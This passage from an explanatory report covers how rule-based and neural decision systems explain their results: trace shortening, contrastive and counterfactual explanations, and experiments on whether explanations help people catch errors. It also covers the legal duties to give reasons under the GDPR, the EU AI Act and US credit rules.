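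| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | – | yes | yes |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | – | yes | yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | yes | yes | yes |

A user with a rating of 3 learns only that the glands raise calcium in the blood and that this causes stones. A user with a rating of 6 gets more steps because she can follow the technical ones. Her explanation still includes high blood calcium because it is important, even though it is too simple for her by its complexity score.

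The program could also explain why a conclusion was uncertain. One of its rules treated bilirubin, a breakdown product of blood, in the fluid around a fetus as a sign that the fetus's red blood cells were breaking down. When a user asked about this rule, the program described the mechanism and then listed other possible causes of the bilirubin, such as the mother's blood getting into the fluid after an injury. MYCIN's numerical weights did not include such reasons.

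The builders had to enter by hand the scores for every concept and a complexity score for every rule. A system with 4,000 rules would require thousands of judgements about what people find difficult. A single rating for each user is also crude, since an accountant who applies for a loan may understand debt ratios well but know nothing about the bank's policy. Wallis and Shortliffe suggested rating users separately on different parts of a subject, but their prototype used one number.

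### From a full trace to two sentences

Shortening is easiest to see on the bank's three rules. A complete trace of the applicant's refusal might run:

1. The form gives savings of one month's repayments, so her savings cover one month.
2. One is less than two.
3. If savings cover less than two months' repayments, assets are weak. So her assets are weak.
4. The credit file gives two late payments in the past year, so she paid late twice.
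5. Two is at least two.
6. Her assets are weak, and she paid late twice.
7. If assets are weak and the applicant paid late at least twice, the risk is high. So the risk is high.
8. The form gives the loan as unsecured, so the loan is unsecured.
9. The risk is high, and the loan is unsecured.
10. If the risk is high and the loan is unsecured, the bank declines it. So the bank declines the loan.

Lines 6 and 9 only repeat earlier results, and lines 1, 4 and 8 each give the same fact twice. Nobody loses anything if the bank cuts the repetition, and most readers can also do without lines 2 and 5. That leaves three facts and three rules. The bank can then merge the rules by replacing "assets are weak" and "the risk is high" with the conditions behind them:

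"We decline unsecured loans to people who paid late at least twice in the past year and whose savings cover less than two months' repayments. You paid late twice, and your savings cover one month."

This is still a sufficient reason for the refusal. It also shows her that one more month of savings would get her past these rules, though she might still be refused under another rule. If the bank cut the first sentence as well, she would know which facts counted against her but not how much she needed to save.

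Merging works here because the chain depends on only three facts. In a five-level chain of 121 rule applications, it would produce a single rule with 243 conditions. A chain of that size should keep its intermediate conclusions, because they group the facts. A reader could start with the three conditions of the top rule, pick the one she doubts, and look at the rule behind it. Following one doubtful condition to the bottom would take her through five rules and 15 conditions, provided she knows which condition to doubt.

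### Finding the smallest proof

If a system can reach a conclusion in several ways, a program can look for the shortest proof. *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard this is in description logics, which are formal languages for defining concepts such as medical terms. The method starts from a list of possible steps, each leading from some statements to a new one. A proof is a selection of these steps that leads from given statements to the conclusion without circular reasoning, and the smallest proof contains the fewest statements.

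A quick method for finding a short proof works outwards from the given statements. Each given statement counts as 1, and each new statement counts as 1 plus the totals for the statements it rests on, using whichever derivation gives the lowest total. This can miss the shortest proof, because the method counts a statement again each time the proof uses it. Suppose a refusal requires two findings, weak assets and a poor history, and both follow from a shared finding that takes five statements to establish. The whole proof has 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 statements, but the method counts the shared part twice and gets 13. If the two findings also had separate proofs of five statements each, the method would count 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 and choose that longer proof.

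Whether a shared finding is worth including depends on what else in the proof uses it. Because of this, deciding whether a proof of a given size exists is NP-complete, even when the list of possible steps is fairly short. In practice this may matter little. On 1,573 tasks from real collections of definitions, the quick method and an exhaustive search always found equivalent proofs. But Alrabbaa and colleagues had first reduced each task to a minimal set of starting statements, which probably made the search easier. (Logicians often call such a set, or a whole derivation, a "justification". Neither contains a justification in the sense used so far, the reason why a rule is sound.)

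The smallest proof may not be the clearest. A proof that went from all the starting statements to the conclusion in one step would be very short, but the reader would have to work out everything in between. Alrabbaa and colleagues also built proofs by eliminating one intermediate term at a time, much as the bank eliminated "assets are weak". These proofs often scored better on measures of complexity than proofs from a standard reasoning program. But their steps follow no fixed set of patterns, so each may take more effort to understand.

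### What readers prefer

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, tested which cuts to an explanation people mind. They took explanations of predictions about extreme weather and illegal activity at sea, and shortened them by leaving out repetition, the rules themselves, or background facts. They recruited 123 people online and analysed the answers of 111, excluding those who gave nonsensical answers or took an implausible amount of time. Each person compared six pairs of explanations and rated both explanations in each pair from 1 to 7.

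The table shows average ratings for two of the five questions. The longer version is the full trace in the first row and the trace without repetition in the other rows.

| What the shorter version left out | "I understand why", shorter | "I understand why", longer | "Satisfying", shorter | "Satisfying", longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 5.73 | 5.84 | 5.57 | 5.14 |
| Rules | 5.35 | 5.97 | 5.09 | 5.74 |
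| Background facts | 6.00 | 6.23 | 5.77 | 5.71 |
| Rules and background facts | 5.34 | 6.44 | 4.95 | 6.24 |

People generally preferred the full explanation, but not because it was longer. They rated it somewhat higher for detail and completeness, yet 65% thought it added no information to the version without repetition. The full explanation of a blizzard warning, for example, listed four forecasts, repeated each one as a conclusion, and then combined two, three and finally all four. Leaving out the rules, which appeared as footnotes, lowered the ratings much more clearly than leaving out the repetition.

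Background facts were harder to judge. Participants found it pointless to read that 35 degrees is more than 25, but one found that humidity levels helped explain why a thunderstorm might set off asthma. Five people with a defence background gave similar answers. One of them valued the definition of illegal fishing, because under the system's rules a ship could be fishing illegally with no fish on board.

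These results support keeping the first sentence of the bank's two-sentence reason. They don't show that anyone could have used an explanation to spot a mistake, because Blom and colleagues measured preferences, not decisions. The full blizzard explanation was also only a few hundred words long, so people might be less patient with a chain of 121 rules.

### Why this and not that

People who ask for a reason often have an alternative in mind. The applicant may want to know why the bank refused her but accepted her colleague. A *contrastive explanation* gives only the differences that led to the different results. If the colleague had the same savings and wanted the same loan but had never paid late, the explanation is the applicant's late payments, however long the rest of the chain is.

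*Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel, 2025) presents a tool that gives several kinds of explanation for the same result. In one example, Alex earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,000 towards debts. That is 40% of income, and the rules require less than 35%, so Alex is refused. The full trace contains the facts, the division and both rules. The shortest explanation gives two reasons for the refusal, that Alex is a person and that the debt-to-income ratio is 0.4, but leaves out the 35% limit.

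The contrastive version compares Alex with Charlie, whom the system accepted. They have the same income, but Charlie's debt payments are $1,000 and his credit score is 700, compared with Alex's 680. The scores do differ, but mentioning them is misleading because the rule that refused Alex doesn't use them, and Alex might spend a year trying to gain 20 points. The tool's counterfactual explanation has a similar fault, because it offers Charlie's figures as the example to follow when debt payments just under $1,750 would bring Alex below the limit. The tool is mainly for engineers who are improving the rules, and they could notice these problems by reading the trace. An applicant would need a version that left out every difference the rules hadn't used.

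Sometimes only the rules that failed can explain why a program chose one option over another. Fandinno and Schulz (2018), in *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming*, describe a program that recommends an implanted lens to Peter, a shortsighted student. His shortsightedness is the only fact in favour of the lens, and it would support glasses, contact lenses or laser surgery equally well. The program rejected glasses because he likes sports, contact lenses because he is afraid to touch his eyes, and surgery because he is a student without rich parents. If Peter asks "Why not glasses?", the explanation only needs to mention that he likes sports.

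The program uses *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming in which people write rules and constraints and a solver finds sets of conclusions that fit them. Fandinno and Schulz surveyed methods for explaining its results and found that nearly all of them include every step of the derivation, so longer derivations still produce longer explanations. The one exception skips the intermediate steps, but its explanations can grow with the number of conditions that require something to be false. The bank's ordered list had many such conditions, because rule 40 applied only if the first 39 rules didn't.

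The number of explanations can grow too. Suppose a light goes off only if someone presses two switches together. To explain why it is still on, a program might name, for each moment since it came on, one switch that nobody pressed. If nobody presses either switch for ten moments, the program has two choices at each moment and 1,024 possible explanations. One method avoids this by assuming that the light stays on unless something changes, and leaving that assumption unexplained. But the same method would also leave the rejected treatments unexplained, reducing Peter's explanation to his shortsightedness. Fandinno and Schulz knew of no method that could treat both cases properly. What a program can safely leave out depends on the listener's question, which the derivation doesn't contain.

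### Putting a proof into prose

Even a short, well-chosen explanation may look like code. A language model can turn it into ordinary prose, but it may get the logic wrong. In *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) tested models' logic on a harder task than rewording an explanation. They gave the models a conclusion and a mixture of relevant and irrelevant definitions, and asked them to pick out the relevant ones and write a step-by-step proof. Some of the definitions came from SNOMED CT, a very large collection of medical terms.

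On SNOMED CT, OpenAI's o4-mini produced entirely correct proofs about 78% of the time. It followed the required format 83% of the time, and 93% of those proofs were entirely correct. The next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored about 53% overall. Both models did consistently well on long chains of the form "every A is a B, every B is a C" and worse on conclusions that combined definitions in more complicated ways, so length alone was not the main difficulty. Irrelevant definitions also lowered accuracy. In a version of the test without worked examples, o4-mini produced correct proofs about 74% of the time when half the definitions were irrelevant, but only 35% of the time when there were twenty irrelevant definitions for each relevant one.

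Both models date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. A bank can also make the task easier by giving the model a finished proof, so that it doesn't have to select or derive anything.

The bank can then check the prose against the formal proof. If a letter refers to three months' savings and the rule requires two, anyone who compares them will find the error. A neural network provides no such proof, and when a language model describes how it reached an answer, a wrong account can look just like a right one. But the check isn't fully automatic. Yang and colleagues could use a program to verify each step only when the proofs were in formal notation, and they had to stop checking the steps once they put the definitions into plain English. A bank could keep the formal proof and label each sentence of the letter with the step it describes, but someone would still have to judge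 whether the two mean the same.

Labels would also show anything the model had added. If the applicant asks why the bank wants two months' savings, a language model can easily write a sensible paragraph about car repairs and lost shifts. None of the three rules contains that reason, so there would be no step to cite for it, and somebody at the bank would have to check whether it was true.

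## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Whether explanations improve decisions depends on how people use them. Even if a bank can show that an explanation is correct, its loan officer can still sign a refusal that somebody should have questioned. Researchers have studied how people use explanations in tasks ranging from reading chest X-rays to solving mazes.

### A fair test

Experiments that compare people who get advice and an explanation with people who get no help can give misleading results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier studies in which explanations seemed to work. In one, people distinguished fake hotel reviews from real ones with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with an AI system that explained its answers. But the system alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people could have improved just by agreeing with it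 more often, whether or not they understood its reasons.

A fairer experiment gives everyone the same advice but only some people the explanation. It also counts separately how often people follow wrong advice (*over-reliance*) and how often they ignore right advice (*under-reliance*).

Suppose a bank's loan officers see 100 files, and the system is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, the officers follow 85% of the right advice and half of the wrong advice, so they make 68 + 10 = 78 correct decisions. With explanations, they follow 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice, so they make 72 + 6 = 78 correct decisions. Their accuracy is the same, but they catch only 6 of the system's 20 mistakes instead of 10, which is a bad result if the bank employs them to catch mistakes.

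When an experiment uses only correct advice, people who agree with the advice more often will be more accurate, even if their judgment hasn't improved. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so part of the improvement it reports may come from people simply agreeing more.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a problem with using outcomes to judge whether people rely too much on advice. Two identical loan applications may get the same favourable advice, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, an officer who followed the advice both times over-relied on it once, although nothing in the files distinguished the two borrowers. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether people follow a system when it is more likely than they are to be right.

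### A formula in plain view

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. For nearly all the apartments, every version predicted the same price.

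People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other people followed an eight-input model with hidden weights, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included apartments that the model was bound to overprice. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was priced $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted them from the apartment itself. When they added a warning that the combination of bedrooms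 and bathrooms was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. There was also no difference in an experiment where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model.

The participants were members of the public who were paid the same however well they did, and an experienced valuer might have noticed the three bathrooms without a warning. The experiments also didn't measure how visible weights help people find a model's faults. The researchers could see how much the model added for a bathroom, so they knew which apartments it would misprice. A readable formula may help a developer or auditor looking for faults, even if it distracts someone deciding a single case.

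### More agreement, right or wrong

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate, so that nobody could do well by copying its answers. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The system was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who got help saw the system's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Participants earned more for correct answers.

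On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who also saw the system's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the system alone. Adding highlights for the recommended answer gave 88%, which is not a significant difference. The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

The average hid that, on beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could easily spot those mistakes anyway.

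Poor highlighting doesn't seem to explain the lack of benefit. The researchers used LIME for some highlights and had a team member choose others by hand, and the hand-picked ones did not make people significantly more accurate. But on the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw hand-picked highlights found the system's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. A bank that asks its officers whether explanations are useful could therefore be told that they are, even if the officers' decisions are no better.

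### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two cases alone and six with a model's advice, and the researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of those six. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

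The clinicians were 73.0% accurate alone. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of about two points between the biased model's results was not significant. Its confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse with heat maps to 7.2 points better, so heat maps might help somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would not make up for the 11.3-point loss.

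Malcom and Smith describe a biased model in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. It predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat map could highlight areas of low bone density. To catch the mistake, a clinician had to notice that the model was responding to low bone density, recognise this as a sign of age, and infer that the model was using age as evidence of pneumonia. The clinician would then still have to diagnose the patient without the model's help.

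### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) estimates the average effect of explanations from 33 studies that scored each decision as right or wrong. Advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16) compared with the same kind of advice without explanations. In Bansal's beer task, where one standard deviation was about 5 percentage points, an improvement of 0.09 would be about half a percentage point.

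Even this may be too optimistic, because the added benefit was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not significant, in those with a low risk. Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar past cases, so a bank can't expect to solve the problem just by switching from one type of explanation to another.

Newer results from specialists are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with and without AI. The AI's predictions made them more accurate, but adding heat maps gave no further significant improvement. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists, as a group, improved significantly when they got explanations as well as predictions.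 Individually, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

| Participants | No advice | Advice alone | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, ordinary model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Clinicians, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Dermatologists | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |

The neurosurgeons and dermatologists all worked both with and without explanations. Haag left out such studies because people may learn from one condition and do better in the next.

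The largest collection of evidence on advice from language models and other generative AI is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

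Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. This is weak evidence that explanations improve judgement, because the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. The comparison is again with people who had no help, so the larger gains could also come from people agreeing more readily with a good system.

According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier experiments found that explanations in ordinary language cause over-reliance, because people tend to believe long, plausible text without checking its accuracy or logic. This doesn't always happen. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of people reading radiology reports, describes tasks that both the AI and unaided readers got wrong. Seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong answer moved people towards the right one, perhaps because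 it made them think again.

The newer studies suggest that explanations help a little on average, but they give little reason to expect that explanations will reliably help people catch a system's mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support. It is still unclear which explanations suit which tasks.

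### The cost of checking

The most convincing answer comes from experiments with mazes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they gain by being right. In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. Some people also saw the AI's path as a coloured line. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

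The line made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. Solving a small maze takes about as little effort as checking a line through it, while solving a large one takes far more effort than checking the line.

The researchers then described the path in words, such as "left, up, right", instead of drawing it. The description was complete, but people had to work through it square by square, and they over-relied on the AI as much as people who got no explanation. A line that turned blue after crossing a wall reduced over-reliance to 0%, though only 15 people saw that version. In the largest mazes, people also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

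The same reasoning applies to a loan officer deciding whether to check a system's yes/no advice. Suppose the advice is wrong in 10% of cases, and avoiding a mistake is worth 20 minutes of the officer's time. A check that catches every mistake is then worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes, so the officer will skip a check that takes five minutes but make one that takes one minute. If the system improves until it is wrong in only 1% of cases, the check is worth 12 seconds. A more accurate system may therefore get less scrutiny, even when the person responsible is behaving sensibly. People don't do this calculation at work, but the maze results suggest that they respond to the same balance between the benefit of checking and the time and effort it takes.

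Fok and Weld used a similar idea to sort 29 earlier results. In five cases, they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people with AI did better than people or AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, people with AI did not do better. In the remaining three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, they may have done better, but advice without explanations worked as well. The 21 failures include feature attributions for lending and predicting reoffending. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, presumably knowing the results. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers changed how much effort checking took and measured the effect.

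Even an inaccurate AI can help if its answers are easy enough to check. Fok and Weld imagine a person who identifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that identifies only 10%, but whose correct answers the person can always recognise. If the person accepted those answers and identified the remaining images alone, they would be right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time.

They also argue that when someone has a single decision to make, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than how easy it is to check. A path through the maze that reaches the exit proves that the exit is right, however the AI found it. Faithfulness matters more to an auditor who wants to know how a system will handle other cases.

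### What a loan officer can check

A loan officer can check whether the facts are right, whether the system applied the bank's policy to them, and whether it missed something important, although nobody can know yet whether the applicant will default next year.

A feature attribution mainly helps the officer check facts. If it gives the largest share to the applicant's debts, the officer knows to check those first. Comparing them with the credit file might take a minute, far less than analysing the whole application. But if the debts are correct, the attribution doesn't help the officer judge whether they should count for so much. It also doesn't show that the applicant was in hospital when she paid late. It could even distract the officer from such things, as the visible weights may have distracted people from the bathrooms.

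With a short rule list, the officer can also check the policy, because comparing the applicant's facts with the bank's three rules takes little time. Such a check would settle more in a benefits office, where eligibility depends largely on the rules rather than on a prediction. The check still wouldn't reveal that the rules had left out diabetes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning people about unusual cases and asking for their own judgement before showing them the model's prediction, and a bank could try both with a rule list.

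A long trace is like the maze path written out in words. It may include every step, but checking them all could take as long as deciding the case again, so an officer who doesn't know which branch to doubt will probably accept the result.

A program could suggest where to look, but not as well as the blue line in the maze, because the researchers knew where the AI had crossed a wall. If a program knew which step of a trace was wrong, it could correct that step itself. Without that knowledge, it can still point out steps that deserve a second look, such as the changed answers that Arkansas eventually listed in its letters. If 12 of a client's 286 answers had changed, she could start with those 12.

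## What does the law require when someone asks for the reasons?

The federal ruling against Arkansas required better notice but didn't decide whether anyone must be able to explain the rules behind a letter. European data protection law goes further for automated decisions, and American law has long required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but neither requires an institution to publish its model.

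### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The main European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. It began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated CK as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets people ask for this information when a decision that significantly affects them is made solely by automated processing. In most such cases they can also give their side, contest the decision and ask for a person to step in.

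Dun & Bradstreet had told CK only that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. It went to court, arguing that it could withhold the rest as a trade secret. In 2019 the court decided that what CK had been told didn't let her understand her score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to act. The city thought Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new since the ruling.

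CK sued again, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed her own data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which people get the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She had reason to check, because the score the agency had sent her showed very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal showed the opposite. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this information EU law required the agency to disclose.

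### What the Court decided

The Court held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. It reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest a decision effectively, which they can't do unless they understand the reasons for it. The explanation therefore has to be concise and easy to follow, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The Court also cited official guidelines under which a company doesn't necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm. But a company can't avoid the duty to explain by arguing that its system is too complex.

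For a credit profile like CK's, the judges thought it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. They left the Vienna court to decide whether it was enough, so a company can't assume that a counterfactual always will be.

According to the judgment, CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the agency used them. The press release isn't binding, but the judgment also requires an explanation of the procedure, so a list of inputs alone would probably not be enough.

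Austrian law generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that out. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must now give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data.

Because the explanation must describe what the company actually did, a plausible but unfaithful one doesn't comply. It is less clear how CK could detect one. The Vienna court had asked whether she must get enough information to check the explanation herself, and the Court's answer doesn't include that requirement. But the Court did hold that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the result it sent her and the one behind the refusal. Someone without two contradictory results would probably have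 to rely on the authority, which can demand all the information it needs from a company.

### A letter to the loan applicant

The bank that refused the woman her $15,000 loan could write a letter of the kind the Court described without knowing what any unit in its network means. It would run the network on altered figures, changing one and keeping the others the same. The bank would have lent to her in any of these cases:

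- Her debt payments took 43% of her income or less, instead of 60%.
- She earned $56,000 or more, with the same share of it going on debt.
- She had no late payments in the past year.

With one late payment instead of two, her score would have been 15.4%, and the bank would still have refused her. She would want to know this before assuming one fewer would be enough.

The bank can safely write "or less" and "or more" because the signs of this network's weights guarantee both. A large network may have no such guarantee, and Günther and colleagues proved that, without one, even a correct counterfactual may provide no information about neighbouring figures.

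If the bank were in the EU, her right to this letter would depend partly on the loan officer. The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, and here a person signed the refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An officer's signature may therefore make no legal difference if the officer just follows the score, although the score in that case came from an outside agency. If the officer actually weighs the file, the applicant may not have this right to an explanation, even though the score influenced the result.

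### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, partly fills this gap. Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of an AI system, even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, public benefits, hiring and policing. Article 86 excludes listed systems that help to run critical infrastructure, such as the water supply.

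Article 86 requires the organisation that uses the system to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank might answer that the system estimated a 23% risk, that the bank's policy is to refuse anyone above 15%, and that the officer saw no reason to make an exception. This describes the system's role well but leaves out the debts and late payments behind the 23%, so it might not cover the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

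Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, like most of the Act. In July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for most listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX and none of the amendments changes it, so its date stayed the same. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the amendments don't change the dates of duties they don't specifically address.

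Even so, hardly anyone can use Article 86 yet. The postponed sections include the rule that classifies listed systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that its credit model won't legally be high-risk until December 2027. The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was in service before that date, the Act applies to the organisations that make or use it only if its design later changes significantly. Every system now used to refuse people is already in service. Read literally, this means nobody can demand an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027, and a bank that keeps its old model unchanged could avoid the duty for longer. The exemption also covers new copies of an old system with the same design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

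A court might read the amendments differently, since lawmakers who wanted to delay the right could have said so. But someone a bank turned down in 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR, if it applies.

Some rule-based systems may not count as AI under the Act. It covers systems that infer outputs from their inputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people, so the bank's three rules could fall outside it. A long chain with an inference engine is more likely to be covered, because the July amendments added a category for expert systems to the codes for bodies that certify AI. Draft EU guidelines from 2026 treat linked systems as one, which would probably make it harder for a bank to avoid the Act by splitting a chain into small programs.

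### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have to give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a person, a rule list or a network made the decision. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The notice can either give the reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The lender can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score, so the loan officer who could say only that 0.23 is more than 0.15 would not have met the duty.

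The lender must give the principal reasons, and they must be factors it actually considered. The official commentary on Regulation B says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, if the age of a car was a reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. A lender that scored people on sock colour, as in Felten's example, could meet the duty by naming it.

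For points cards, the commentary describes two ways to find the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the reasons. Suppose she gets 8 points for her debts and 5 for her payment history. If applicants who barely passed average 20 and 15, her shortfalls are 12 and 10, so her debts come first. If all applicants average 16 and 17, her shortfalls are 8 and 12, so her payment history comes first. A letter listing four reasons would include both, but on a card with 50 factors, the lender's choice of comparison could determine which reasons she is given.

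The duty to give reasons remained in place after a major change to Regulation B in 2026. The changes took effect on 21 July, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a summary by the CFPB, the federal agency that wrote the rule. They concern disparate impact, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes. Disparate impact means that a practice harms a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended it.

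The change may still make the reasons less useful. The law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that the rule expressly removes the test for disparate impact. Suppose an applicant learns that a model counted her short time at her address against her, and that counting this factor mostly affects one ethnic group. She can still argue under Regulation B that the lender meant to discriminate, but she can no longer argue that the effect alone is unlawful.

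### What bank supervisors look at

American bank supervisors also issue guidance on models, mainly because a bad model can cost a bank money. In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, good practice includes documenting how a model works, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and having it criticized by independent experts with enough influence to get it changed. When evaluating a model's theory isn't practical, the agencies suggest measuring its interpretability or comparing it with other models.

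None of this gives an applicant any rights, and the guidance isn't enforceable against banks. The agencies expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The April guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It also excludes fixed rule-based processes that aren't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. So the guidance covers the bank's small network but may not cover a chain of 200 policy rules, even if the chain is harder to check. The agencies leave the excluded tools to a bank's general risk management.

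In November the OCC published a framework for examining generative and agentic AI. One factor in the framework is whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for a credit-refusal notice, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers. A simple system isn't automatically low-risk under the framework. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a simple rule-based program with the power to make transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents.

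The framework creates no new requirements, but it gives examiners practical things to look for. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* mentions records complete enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. A bank would need such records to answer an applicant who asks for reasons weeks later, especially if it has changed the model in the meantime.

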